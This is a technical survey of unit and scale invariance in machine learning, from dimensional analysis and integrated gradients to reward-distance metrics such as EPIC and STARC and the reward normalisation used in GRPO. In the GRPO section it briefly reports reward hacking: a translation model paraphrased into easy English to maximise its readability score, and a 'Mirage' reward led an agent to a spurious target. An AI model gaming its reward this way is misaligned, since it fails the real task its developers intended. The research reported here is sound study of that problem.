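Scores such as CKA and CCA, which are used to compare networks, change under some changes of coordinates but not others. Physicists more often handle arbitrary units with dimensional analysis. They combine measurements so that the units cancel, and anything they compute from these combinations is the same in every system of units.

### The Buckingham pi theorem

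Suppose the time t of one swing of a pendulum can depend only on its mass m, its length L and the acceleration of gravity g. The units of these three are kilograms, metres, and metres per second squared. A formula for t can hold in every system of units only if its right-hand side is a time, so one looks for exponents that make

mᵃ Lᵇ gᶜ

come out in seconds. Nothing can cancel the kilograms, so a = 0. Only g contains seconds, to the power −2, so c = −1/2, and the metres then cancel if b = 1/2. The result is

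t = C √(L/g)

where C is a pure number. Without an experiment, one learns that the mass is irrelevant and that a pendulum four times as long takes twice as long to swing. The starting angle also matters for wide swings. Since an angle has no unit, dimensional analysis can't restrict its role, and C becomes an unknown function of the angle. One still has to measure that function, but it has one input instead of four.

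The Buckingham pi theorem, from 1914, generalises this. Any relation that holds in every system of units can be written as a relation between dimensionless quantities, and the number of independent ones is the number of original quantities minus the number of independent units. The pendulum has five quantities (t, m, L, g and the angle) and three units, which leaves two dimensionless quantities, t√(g/L) and the angle. Units that always occur in the same combination count once. For example, three speeds involve metres and seconds only as metres per second, so they leave two dimensionless ratios.

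### Machine learning with declared units

*Dimensionless machine learning* (Villar, Yao and colleagues, 2022) turns the theorem into a method for training models on physical data. The user declares the unit of every input. An algorithm finds products of powers of the inputs in which all units cancel, and any ordinary model can then be trained on those products. The model outputs a pure number, so the last step multiplies it by a combination of inputs that has the unit of the desired answer.

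They tested this on a double pendulum with springs in place of rods. Two neural networks of the same size learned to predict its motion from 30,000 examples, in which all masses, spring constants and natural lengths were between 1 and 2. One network received ordinary inputs and the other dimensionless ones. The table gives the average relative error on three sets of test data.

| Test data | Ordinary inputs | Dimensionless inputs |
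|---|---|---|
| Same range as in training | 0.0055 | 0.0061 |
| Every quantity that involves kilograms multiplied by a factor between 3 and 7 | 0.3669 | 0.0089 |
| Masses, spring constants and lengths between 1 and 5 | 0.1885 | 0.0435 |

The method brings no gain on data similar to the training data. The second row amounts to a change in the unit of mass, which leaves the dimensionless inputs the same as in the first row, so its result, which looks the most impressive, follows from the construction. The third row is a harder test because ratios such as that of the two masses also fall outside the training range. The dimensionless network's error grows sevenfold there but is still less than a quarter of the other network's.

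Using only dimensionless terms can also shrink the search for a formula. To find the energy of a single springy pendulum, Villar and colleagues listed products of powers of the inputs as candidate terms. Of the 187,500 candidates, only 286 were dimensionless. Regression on those 286 recovered the exact formula, but it failed when they added 500 random terms from the full list.

### Moving a controller to a different machine

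*Dimensionless Policies Based on the Buckingham π Theorem* (Girard, 2023) applies the theorem to control policies, the rules that determine a machine's action in each state. Its main example is a motor swinging a pendulum upright. The policy gives the torque τ for every angle θ and angular velocity v. The best policy also depends on m, g, the length l, the motor's maximum torque τ_max, and a weight q, also in units of torque, that sets how strongly the task penalises deviations from upright.

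Dividing each torque by mgl, the pull of gravity on a horizontal pendulum, and the velocity by √(g/l) leaves

τ/(mgl) = F(θ, v/√(g/l), q/(mgl), τ_max/(mgl))

Girard proves that a policy transfers exactly between two pendulums if the last two quantities are the same for both. For example, the best policy for a pendulum of 1 kg and 1 m with a maximum torque of 5 newton metres transfers to one of 1 kg and 2 m if the maximum torque and q are both doubled. The torque for the longer pendulum at 1 radian per second is then twice the torque the old policy gives at the same angle and 1.41 radians per second. We can calculate this without knowing how the old policy works internally.

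Girard computed the best policy separately for each of nine tasks, in three groups of similar tasks. Within each group, the policies were the same after scaling, apart from small errors from the grid used in the computation. For these policies to match, tasks don't need the same τ_max/(mgl) if the motor is so strong that the policy rarely reaches the torque limit, or the same q/(mgl) if the motor is so weak that the policy almost always uses full torque.

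Two years later, Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard (2025), in *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem*, scaled policies trained with reinforcement learning, without retraining them. They compared each scaled policy with naive transfer, which applies the old policy unchanged to the new machine.

For the physical test, the researchers trained a policy in simulation and ran it on a real pendulum with various masses, lengths and torque limits. Three of the settings were similar, with τ_max/(mgl) at about 0.41 in each. The scaled policy earned high rewards in more settings than the naive one. The same was true on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. On robots similar to the original, the scaled policy earned as much as it had on the original. When the researchers changed only the body length, which breaks the similarity, the guarantee no longer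 applied, but the scaled policy still did well on a wider range of robots than the naive one. They report the rewards only in plots, so it is hard to say how large the advantage was.

Exact similarity is demanding because several physical parameters must change together. If HalfCheetah's legs become twice as long at the same total mass, the joints must become twice as stiff, their damping must grow by a factor of 2.8 and the inertia of the motors by a factor of 4. These changes are possible in a simulator but mostly impractical in hardware. Exact transfer is also guaranteed only if the list of physical quantities is complete. The pendulum's list omits friction, so exact transfer to the real device was not guaranteed, though the good results there suggest that friction mattered little.

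Leaving out an input can also ruin the result, as a historical example in Villar and colleagues' paper shows. To predict the light from a hot body, a physicist before 1900 would have listed four inputs: wavelength λ, temperature T, the speed of light c and Boltzmann's constant k, which converts temperatures into energies. Because their units are independent, these quantities have no dimensionless combination, so the method can return only one formula, a constant times ckT/λ⁴. This formula fits long wavelengths but fails badly at short ones. The missing input is Planck's constant, which the method cannot discover.

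### Activations have no declared units

Activations have no declared units. If every coordinate can have its own unit, as with ReLU outputs, an activation with 4,096 entries has 4,096 quantities and 4,096 independent units, so Buckingham's count leaves no dimensionless quantities. The only unit-independent information in a single activation is then the sign of each coordinate, which for ReLU outputs means whether it is zero.

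Going further requires other quantities with the same units. One can divide each coordinate by its standard deviation over a dataset, as correlation PCA does, divide it by its value for a reference input, or multiply it by the weight applied to it. Each option gives one dimensionless number per coordinate, but the numbers differ between options. Dimensional analysis doesn't determine which option to use, because that depends on what one wants to compare the activation with.

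The architecture determines some of the units. One can add only quantities with the same unit, so the ratio of reward to KL penalty in reinforcement learning is dimensionless. RMS normalisation adds the squares of all coordinates in the residual stream, so these coordinates must share a unit, and ratios between them are meaningful. Functions such as the exponential are defined only for pure numbers, so the scores that enter a softmax are dimensionless.

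Uhlmann (2026), in *Unit-Consistent (UC) Adjoint for GSD and Backprop in Deep Learning Applications*, goes through the common operations of a network in much the same way. The result agrees with the earlier list of rescalings that a network's weights can absorb. The weights can absorb a change of unit wherever the architecture does not fix that unit.

### Gradient times activation

A common way to measure how much a coordinate contributes to an output is to multiply its activation by the gradient of the output. If a change of units multiplies coordinate i by dᵢ, the gradient for that coordinate is divided by dᵢ, and the product stays the same:

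(dᵢhᵢ) × (Gᵢ/dᵢ) = hᵢGᵢ

The gradient alone depends on the choice of units. In the earlier reward-model example, the gradient is the readout vector, which changes from (1, 1) to (1, 0.1) when we measure length in tens of words instead of hundreds. Friendliness then seems ten times as important as length. But for a response that is one point friendlier and a hundred words longer than average, multiplying each gradient component by the response's difference from average gives 1 for both features in either unit.

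These products still depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees can turn both the activation (1, 1) and the gradient (1, 1) into (1.41, 0), which changes the products from 1 and 1 to 2 and 0 but leaves their sum unchanged. In a residual stream, where the weights can absorb a rotation, the product for a single raw coordinate therefore isn't a fact about what the model computes. In a sparse autoencoder, however, a dictionary entry with activity f and decoder vector v contributes f(G·v), which stays the same when one rotates the stream and the dictionary together, or when one doubles v and halves f.

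### The choice of zero

Multiplying an input by its gradient doesn't give a unit-invariant result when a change of units moves the zero. Suppose a model's score rises by 2 for every degree Celsius. At 10 °C, gradient times input is 20. In Fahrenheit, the input is 50 and the gradient is 2/1.8, or about 1.11, so the product is about 55.6.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list a requirement that rules this out. An attribution method divides a model's prediction among the input features. Affine scale invariance demands that a feature's share not depend on its unit or on its zero point, and their example is also temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Integrated gradients, one of the methods they compare, uses a baseline input x′ and computes

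IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x)

With a baseline of 0 °C, the temperature's share is 10 × 2 = 20. In Fahrenheit the baseline is 32 and the share is 18 × 1.11, which is again 20. The shares of all features add up to f(x) − f(x′).

A proof in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) covers a family of methods that add up gradients along a path. It uses the same cancellation, in which the difference from the baseline grows by the factor that shrinks the gradient. Affine scale invariance also helps to single out integrated gradients. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), integrated gradients is the only method based on monotone paths (paths along which no feature reverses direction) that satisfies this axiom and treats interchangeable features alike. Some stronger claims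 of uniqueness have gaps, which *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) traces to cost-sharing theorems. These theorems assume that the function never decreases and that no share is negative, but neither assumption holds for neural networks in general.

The axiom removes the dependence on units but doesn't specify the baseline. In the example, changing the baseline from 0 °C to 20 °C makes the temperature's share −20. The baseline also has to be converted along with the data. Zero is a different temperature in Celsius than in Fahrenheit, while the average is the same temperature in both. But the average depends on a dataset, as whitening does, and it doesn't represent a missing feature, as a baseline is supposed to. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) warns that neither zero nor the mean is always a good choice.

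For activations, zero is well defined because the rescalings that ReLU permits don't move it. In a ReLU network without biases, the gradient is also constant along the line from zero to the activation, so gradient times activation equals integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. But zero may not be a sensible baseline. For the XLNet coordinate that averages 180, a baseline of zero gives credit for the effect of its full value, while a baseline at the mean gives credit only for the effect of its departure from 180. People usually want to know what distinguishes this input from others, and the mean baseline seems closer to measuring that.

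### An inverse that respects units

Products of gradients and activations describe one input at a time. To study a weight matrix itself, researchers usually use its singular values or pseudoinverse, both of which depend on the units.

Given an output y = Aθ, the pseudoinverse of a matrix A returns the shortest input that produces y. Changing the units can change which input is shortest. *A Generalized Matrix Inverse that is Consistent with Respect to Diagonal Transformations* (Uhlmann, 2026; first appeared in 2018) gives an example in which A has two identical rows, (0.5, −0.5). The pseudoinverse of A has the rows (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), so for the output (1, 1) it returns the input (1, −1).

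If we now measure the second variable in units half as large, for both inputs and outputs, its numbers double and the matrix has rows (0.5, −0.25) and (1, −0.5). The output becomes (1, 2), and the old answer converts to (1, −2). But the pseudoinverse of the new matrix, with rows (0.32, 0.64) and (−0.16, −0.32), returns (1.6, −0.8), which is (1.6, −0.4) in the old units. Both answers are correct, since in the old units any input whose first entry exceeds its second by 2 gives the output (1, 1). They differ because the pseudoinverse returns the shortest such input, and (1, −1) is the shortest in the old units but not in the new ones.

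Uhlmann's remedy is to bring the matrix to a standard scale first:

1. Multiply the rows and columns by positive factors until the absolute values of the nonzero entries in each row and each column multiply to one. Call the result X = LAR, where the diagonal matrices L and R contain the factors.
2. Take the ordinary pseudoinverse of X.
3. Multiply it by R on the left and L on the right.

Both versions of the example give the same X, whose rows are both (1, −1), because changing units only alters the factors that step 1 removes. For the matrix in new units, step 3 gives the rows (0.5, 0.25) and (−1, −0.5). This result equals the old pseudoinverse converted to the new units, and it correctly returns (1, −2).

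For a matrix without zeros, one can compute step 1 by taking the logarithms of the absolute values and subtracting row and column averages until every row and column averages zero. For a matrix with zeros, a fast iteration computes it. Scaling to a product of one is always possible, and the scaled matrix is unique. Scaling to a sum of one, which might seem more natural, is impossible with finite factors for some matrices, such as one with the rows (a, b) and (0, c).

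### Unit-invariant singular values

The singular values of X are the unit-invariant singular values of A. In the example, changing the units changes the ordinary singular values from 1 and 0 to 1.25 and 0, but the unit-invariant singular values stay at 2 and 0.

Unlike ordinary singular values, unit-invariant singular values can change under rotation. Rotating the axes on both sides can turn A into a matrix with a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere. Its ordinary singular values are still 1 and 0, but the larger unit-invariant one falls from 2 to 1. Uhlmann presents the two inverses as tools for different problems, and also constructs a mixed inverse for systems in which some variables have separate units and others share a space that can be rotated.

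Very small entries cause a second problem, which could be serious for neural networks because many of their weights are close to zero. A matrix with the rows (1, 1) and (0.0001, 1) scales to (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10), and its unit-invariant singular values are 10.1 and 9.9. If we replace the 0.0001 with zero, the scaling leaves out that entry and the values become 1.62 and 0.62, so removing a negligible weight can change the result greatly. Uhlmann mentions another measure of row size, which varies continuously as an entry goes to zero and would probably suit networks better.

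One-sided versions avoid much of this. *Generalised Entanglement Entropies from Unit-Invariant Singular Value Decomposition* (Caputa, Saha and Sułkowski, 2025) explains them. One divides each row by its Euclidean length and then takes the ordinary singular values, which stay the same when one rescales the rows or rotates on the column side. The matrix that carries a transformer's residual stream into a layer of ReLU units has exactly these freedoms once the gains of the normalisation are folded in, because its columns correspond to the stream and its rows to the hidden units. For the matrix that leads back into the stream, one would normalise the columns instead. Inside an attention head, where the values allow any invertible map, one can multiply the value and output matrices and use the ordinary singular values of the product.

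No one appears to have computed unit-invariant singular values for the weights of a trained network. Caputa and colleagues use them to measure quantum entanglement. They also show that the values follow a quarter-circle distribution for large random matrices, which would be a useful baseline for studying how training changes them.

The nearest proposal for neural networks, by Uhlmann, concerns training. The gradient for a weight has the reciprocal of the weight's unit, so an ordinary gradient step subtracts quantities with different units. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight of 1 with a gradient of 1 shrinks by 10%. If a change of units turns the weight into 10 and the gradient into 0.1, the same learning rate shrinks it by only 0.1%. Uhlmann multiplies the gradient by the squares of the scaling factors, 100 in this case, so that both weights shrink by 10%. He suggests that the rule could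 make normalisation layers unnecessary, but gives only a derivation, with no experiments. The rule is exact for plain ReLU networks. Normalisation layers break the symmetry it relies on, so in current language models it could apply only to individual layers.

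## Comparing reward functions that differ in scale or shaping

Rewards have arbitrary units too. If a developer multiplies every reward by ten, the behaviour that earned the most still earns the most. Developers can also add certain shaping terms to a reward without changing the best behaviour, and these terms can make two equivalent rewards look very different. To check whether a learned reward matches the intended one, researchers need a distance between rewards that ignores both changes.

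### Scaling, shaping and redistribution

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action a in a state s, moves to a state s′ and receives the reward R(s, a, s′). Its return is the sum of all rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. Multiplying R by a positive constant multiplies every return by that constant and so doesn't change how policies rank.

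Potential shaping starts from an arbitrary number Φ(s) for each state, the potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. Over a whole run, these additions change the return by

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

When the shaping terms are summed over a run, every potential cancels except that of the starting state. The agent's actions can't affect where it starts, so shaping doesn't change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999, and also that no other added term preserves the best policy in every environment. If a run can end, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) adds the condition that the potential of every final state must be zero.

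Designers use shaping to reward progress towards a distant goal. Shaping can preserve the best policy but greatly change how easily an agent learns it, as the title of *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) suggests. For example, if the potential of each state equals the best return achievable from there, an agent can identify the best action from the next shaped reward alone.

When an action's outcome is random, different rewards can give the same expected returns. Suppose an action leads to each of two outcomes half of the time. Rewards of 0 and 2 for the outcomes then have the same average as rewards of 1 and 1. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) call this kind of change S′-redistribution in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The averages match only while the probabilities stay the same. If the first outcome becomes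 nine times as likely as the second, they become 0.2 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that data which cannot rule out S′-redistribution can leave a reward almost unconstrained wherever a new environment behaves differently from the old one.

### What human comparisons determine

The Bradley-Terry model uses only score differences, and raters usually compare two answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the predictions. This is potential shaping again, with the prompt as the starting state. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves the matching result that shaping preserves preferences between distributions of runs if and only if those distributions share the same starting states. If an answer to one prompt scores 5 and an answer to another scores 3, the scores therefore give no reason to think the first answer is better.

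The data do determine the scale. Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the difference gives

r₁ − r₂ = log(P / (1 − P))

where P is the probability that a rater prefers response 1. If 90% of raters prefer it, the gap has to be 2.2 points. Doubling all scores would predict 99%, which the data would contradict. The unit of reward is thus a unit of log-odds, and it depends on how consistent the raters are. Suppose a less careful group of raters has the same preferences but picks the better response only 60% of the time. The gap shrinks to 0.41, less than a fifth of its former size, even though the responses are the same.

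Inconsistency among raters' comparisons makes it possible to recover the scale of a reward function. Skalse and colleagues show that perfectly consistent comparisons contain less information, because they reveal which response is better but not by how much. With perfectly consistent comparisons, a reward model can always fit the data a little better by scaling up all its scores, so its final scale depends on when training stops and how strongly training penalises large weights. Skalse and colleagues also caution that recovering the scale relies heavily on raters' mistakes having exactly the assumed form.

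### Only the ratio of reward to β matters

When developers train a language model on a reward, they usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀. For each prompt, the new model π should maximise

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where y is a response drawn from π, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Define

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it turns the objective into

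β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first part doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions are equal, so the best model is π*. Adding a constant to all scores for a prompt multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor, so the constant cancels. Multiplying the scores by a positive number does not cancel, but it has no effect if β is multiplied by the same number. Skalse and colleagues give a formula of the same form for agents that earn a bonus for acting randomly. For a single decision, their formula corresponds to a starting model that makes all responses equally likely.

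The ratio has a concrete meaning for two responses:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) × e^((r₁ − r₂)/β)

With Bradley-Terry scores and β = 1, training multiplies the starting odds by the raters' own odds, which are 9 to 1 if 90% prefer the first response. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. If 60% prefer the first response, as with the less careful raters, the raters' odds are 1.5 to 1 and the multiplier at β = 0.1 is about 58. A value such as β = 0.1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward.

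### EPIC

The simplest way to compare two rewards is to train an agent on each and compare the agents. This takes a lot of compute, and a poor result could come from either a bad reward or failed training. The comparison can also miss errors in a reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly chooses A while it is available, but chooses C, the user's least preferred option, when it isn't.

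Their alternative, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), compares the rewards directly in two steps. The first removes shaping. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s, over randomly drawn actions and next states, and let M be the average of m(s) over random states. The canonical reward is

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

Shaping lowers m(s) by Φ(s), apart from the same constant in every state. The terms γm(s′) and −m(s) therefore cancel the added γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and the last term cancels the leftover constants.

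The second step computes the Pearson correlation ρ between two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions and converts it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they are perfectly correlated, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are opposites. Correlation ignores positive scaling, so computing it after removing shaping gives a distance that neither scale nor shaping affects.

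An example world has two states, "away" and "goal", and a discount of 0.5. The original reward is 1 for every step that ends at the goal. The shaped version uses a potential of 4 for the goal and 0 for away. All averages weight the two states equally and the four transitions equally.

| Reward | Stay away | Reach goal | Leave goal | Stay at goal | Euclidean distance from original | EPIC distance |
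|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten times the original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 12.7 | 0 |
| Shaped | 0 | 3 | −4 | −1 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Reward for moving | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| Opposite | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2.8 | 1 |

The opposite reward is closer to the original in Euclidean distance than either of the two equivalent rewards is. Under the shaped reward, staying at the goal is still better than leaving and coming straight back, even though the reward for staying is negative. An agent that stays forever has a return of −2, while one that leaves and comes straight back has −3. Skipping the first step and correlating the raw rewards would put the shaped reward at a distance of 0.45 from the original.

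For a reward model that scores single answers, removing shaping amounts to subtracting each prompt's average score. Suppose one model scores two answers to one prompt 1 and 2, and two answers to a second prompt 5 and 6. Another model scores the same answers 2 and 1, then 6 and 5. The models rank each prompt's answers in opposite orders, yet their raw scores have a correlation of 0.88 because both score the second prompt's answers higher. Subtracting the averages changes the correlation to −1.

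### Does a small distance predict good behaviour?

In the main experiment, Gleave and colleagues used simulated data derived from the true reward to learn rewards for an agent that has to move around a wall to reach a target. They learned one reward by regression on true reward values, another from comparisons between runs, and two by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from demonstrations. They measured each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, using transitions from an agent that acts at random, an expert, or a mixture of both. Then they trained new agents on each reward and recorded their return under the true reward, where values closer to zero are better.

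| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, same maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
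| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance clearly separates the good learned rewards from the bad ones, even for the maze with the moved wall. But it doesn't reliably rank the good ones, since in that maze the agent trained on comparisons did better than the one trained on the true reward.

The researchers built the "Mirage" reward to defeat the method. It equals the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it is larger than at the target. Neither the random agent nor the expert tends to go there, so the distance computed on either one's transitions is tiny, but an agent trained on this reward heads for the spot. Only the mixture of transitions revealed the problem.

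EPIC also comes with a guarantee. Following the policy that is best for R_B instead of the one that is best for R_A loses at most

16K ‖R_A‖ D / (1 − γ)

in return under R_A, where K is large if the best policies often make transitions that are rare in the chosen set. Mirage is such a case. Even under ideal conditions the bound is loose. With K = 1, γ = 0.99 and rewards that are always 1 or −1, no two returns can differ by more than 200, and the bound exceeds 200 as soon as D is above 0.125.

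### Impossible transitions

To compute m(s), EPIC averages over random next states, including ones the agent could never reach in one step. A learned reward has not been trained on such transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room, for which a learned reward is likely to return an arbitrary number. The paper's Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) instead draws next states from a model of the environment.

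One test compared EPIC and DARD on a reward that equals a shaped copy of the true reward on every possible transition and is random noise on impossible ones. In a simulation of an agent avoiding bouncing balls, this reward's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.64, and its DARD distance was zero. With a simulated robot arm, EPIC ranked two learned rewards in the wrong order. The reward learned by regression had a distance of 0.182 and led to a return of 82.3, while the reward learned from comparisons had a smaller distance, 0.165, but led to a return of 32.8. DARD ranked them correctly, but its distances, 0.050 for regression and 0.064 for comparisons, don't show how much worse the second reward was.

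DARD assumes that the environment will keep behaving as it does in the model. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works poorly when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, as in robot simulations with very short time steps, because the comparison then mostly measures noise.

### STARC and its case against EPIC

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) argues that a reward distance should be small exactly when optimising the wrong reward does little harm. It measures harm as a share of the gap between the best and the worst policy. EPIC's guarantee instead uses the size of the reward, which can be huge when that gap is small. For example, shaping can produce rewards in the thousands when the best and worst policies differ by a single point. A policy that loses that point is the worst possible, but the loss is tiny relative to the size of the reward. *STARC* also proves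 that EPIC can assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment.

STARC is a family of distances that meet the stricter standard. One member uses V(s), the expected return from state s under some fixed policy, such as acting at random:

C(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

Averaging over the next states S′ that the action can lead to removes the effect of redistributing reward among them. Shaping lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so it also cancels. One then divides each canonical reward by its norm and measures the distance between the results. For every metric in this family, the worst possible loss lies between two fixed multiples of the distance.

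In 49,152 pairs of rewards from small random environments, the correlation between distance and loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for this version of STARC. Using a norm that sums absolute values instead of squares raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. With one pair of norms, the correlation for EPIC's canonical rewards fell to 0.052.

The method is much less exact in larger environments, where distances must be estimated. For the simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90, although the correct value is zero. The estimated distance between the true reward and its opposite was 1.71. Skalse and colleagues suggest that noise adds up because the calculation sums absolute values. The estimates still put the rewards in the expected order, but someone who saw only the 0.90 couldn't tell that the two rewards were equivalent.

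STARC's precision also limits it to one environment. The rewards (0, 2) and (1, 1) from the example of chance have a STARC distance of zero when both outcomes are equally likely, but they lead to different behaviour when the odds change. EPIC is designed to allow for such changes, so it is the more cautious choice when developers plan to use a reward in new conditions.

### Few observed transitions

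A 10 by 10 grid has 10,000 pairs of starting and next squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that the sample version of EPIC divides the sum of the observed rewards by the number of transitions there would be if none were missing. In a test with eight states, where every canonical reward should have been near zero, the canonical rewards had a standard deviation of 2.84 when a third of the transitions were missing and 7.36 when 77% were missing.

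Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) averages over next states that occur in the data. This leaves some potentials uncancelled, so the formula adds four more averages, taken one step further ahead, to cancel them. The researchers then used SRRD, EPIC and DARD to identify which of several agents had produced a reward, by finding the most similar known rewards. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 combinations of task and reward type, and more accurate than DARD in 24, also significantly. With the game score in StarCraft II, for example, SRRD was right 76.5% of the time, versus 67.4% for EPIC and 69.5% for DARD.

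SRRD also has the lowest proven upper bound on the error from leftover shaping, a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's. But this error is measured relative to the number of terms in each formula, and SRRD has eight terms where the others have four, so at least part of the advantage comes from how the error is defined. The accuracy results are better evidence, but Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of them because estimating V(s) can take almost as much computation as training an agent.

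| Distance | What it requires | What the analyst still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Rewards for arbitrary pairs of states | Distributions over states, actions and transitions |
| DARD | A model of the environment | That model, and distributions over actions and transitions |
| STARC | Samples from the environment and a value function | The canonical form, the norm and the final distance measure |
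| SRRD | Observed transitions | How to collect them |

All four distances also require the right discount factor γ, because shaping with one value of γ doesn't cancel under another. Nyanhongo and colleagues didn't know γ in their identification experiment and had to tune it. The experiments used simulated worlds, games, robots and hospital records, so it is unclear how well the distances would work for the reward models of language assistants.

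### Adding rewards together

Developers often train on several rewards at once, and then scale matters even without a KL penalty. Suppose they add a correctness reward of 0 or 1 to a style score from 0 to 1. A correct answer in the worst style then gets the same total reward as a wrong answer in the best style. If they rescale the style score to run from 0 to 100, correctness barely affects the total. As with a readout vector, the weights in such a sum have to change with the units.

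Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method for language models, normalises the total reward. For each prompt, the model generates a group of answers, and each answer receives an advantage

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. Dividing by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards means that multiplying the total reward by a constant has no effect on the advantage A, but it also gives prompts different weights. Suppose correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0. If 8 of 16 answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, and a correct answer's advantage exceeds a wrong one's by 2. If only one is correct, the standard deviation is 0.24 and the difference is 4.1. The division also changes how much the reward counts relative to a KL penalty, because dividing the reward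 by a small number has roughly the same effect as lowering the penalty's coefficient β for that prompt.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) identifies noise as a further problem. The lower bound on the error of the gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so a prompt with a tenth of the usual standard deviation has a bound a hundred times as high, other things being equal. A variant called Dr. GRPO avoids favouring prompts of a certain difficulty by not dividing by the standard deviation, but this makes its advantages depend on the unit of reward again.

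Neither version determines how much different rewards count relative to each other. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that, for uncorrelated rewards and large groups, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is σᵢ/σ, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i and σ is that of the total reward. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the model learns almost entirely from the second.

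The same problem appeared in translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. GRPO raised the readability score of Llama-3.2-3B from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case, the model paraphrased the sentence in easy English instead of translating it, and scored 0.99 for readability. A separate language model acting as judge preferred the GRPO model's translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time.

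### Normalising each reward separately

MO-GRPO applies the formula for A to each reward separately and adds the results, so changing the unit or zero point of any single reward has no effect. In the translation task, readability rose only to 0.69, but accuracy also rose, to 0.66. The judge preferred the new translations 68.8% of the time, compared with 42.6% for Dr. GRPO.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use the same formula and then normalise the sum again over the whole batch of prompts. They argue that GRPO loses information. Suppose two answers are scored on two rewards, each 0 or 1. GRPO gives the answers advantages of 0.71 and −0.71 whether the better one wins on one reward or on both. Normalising each reward separately gives 1.41 and −1.41 when the better answer wins on both. *BalCapRL* (2026) adds that GRPO can't distinguish answers with the same total reward but different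 strengths.

That last point is an advantage only if the total was already wrong. If the weights express what the developer wants, two answers with equal totals should count equally. Separate normalisation also makes the relative weight of the rewards vary between prompts. Suppose correctness and staying under a length limit have separate rewards with equal weights. Correctness counts about twice as much as length when one of 16 answers is correct and 8 are short enough, but only about half as much when 8 are correct and 15 are short enough.

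This may help explain a result from Liu and colleagues. Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of answers over the length limit, which they attribute to length being much easier to learn than correctness. Giving the length reward only for correct answers was more effective. The table shows their results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems.

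| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

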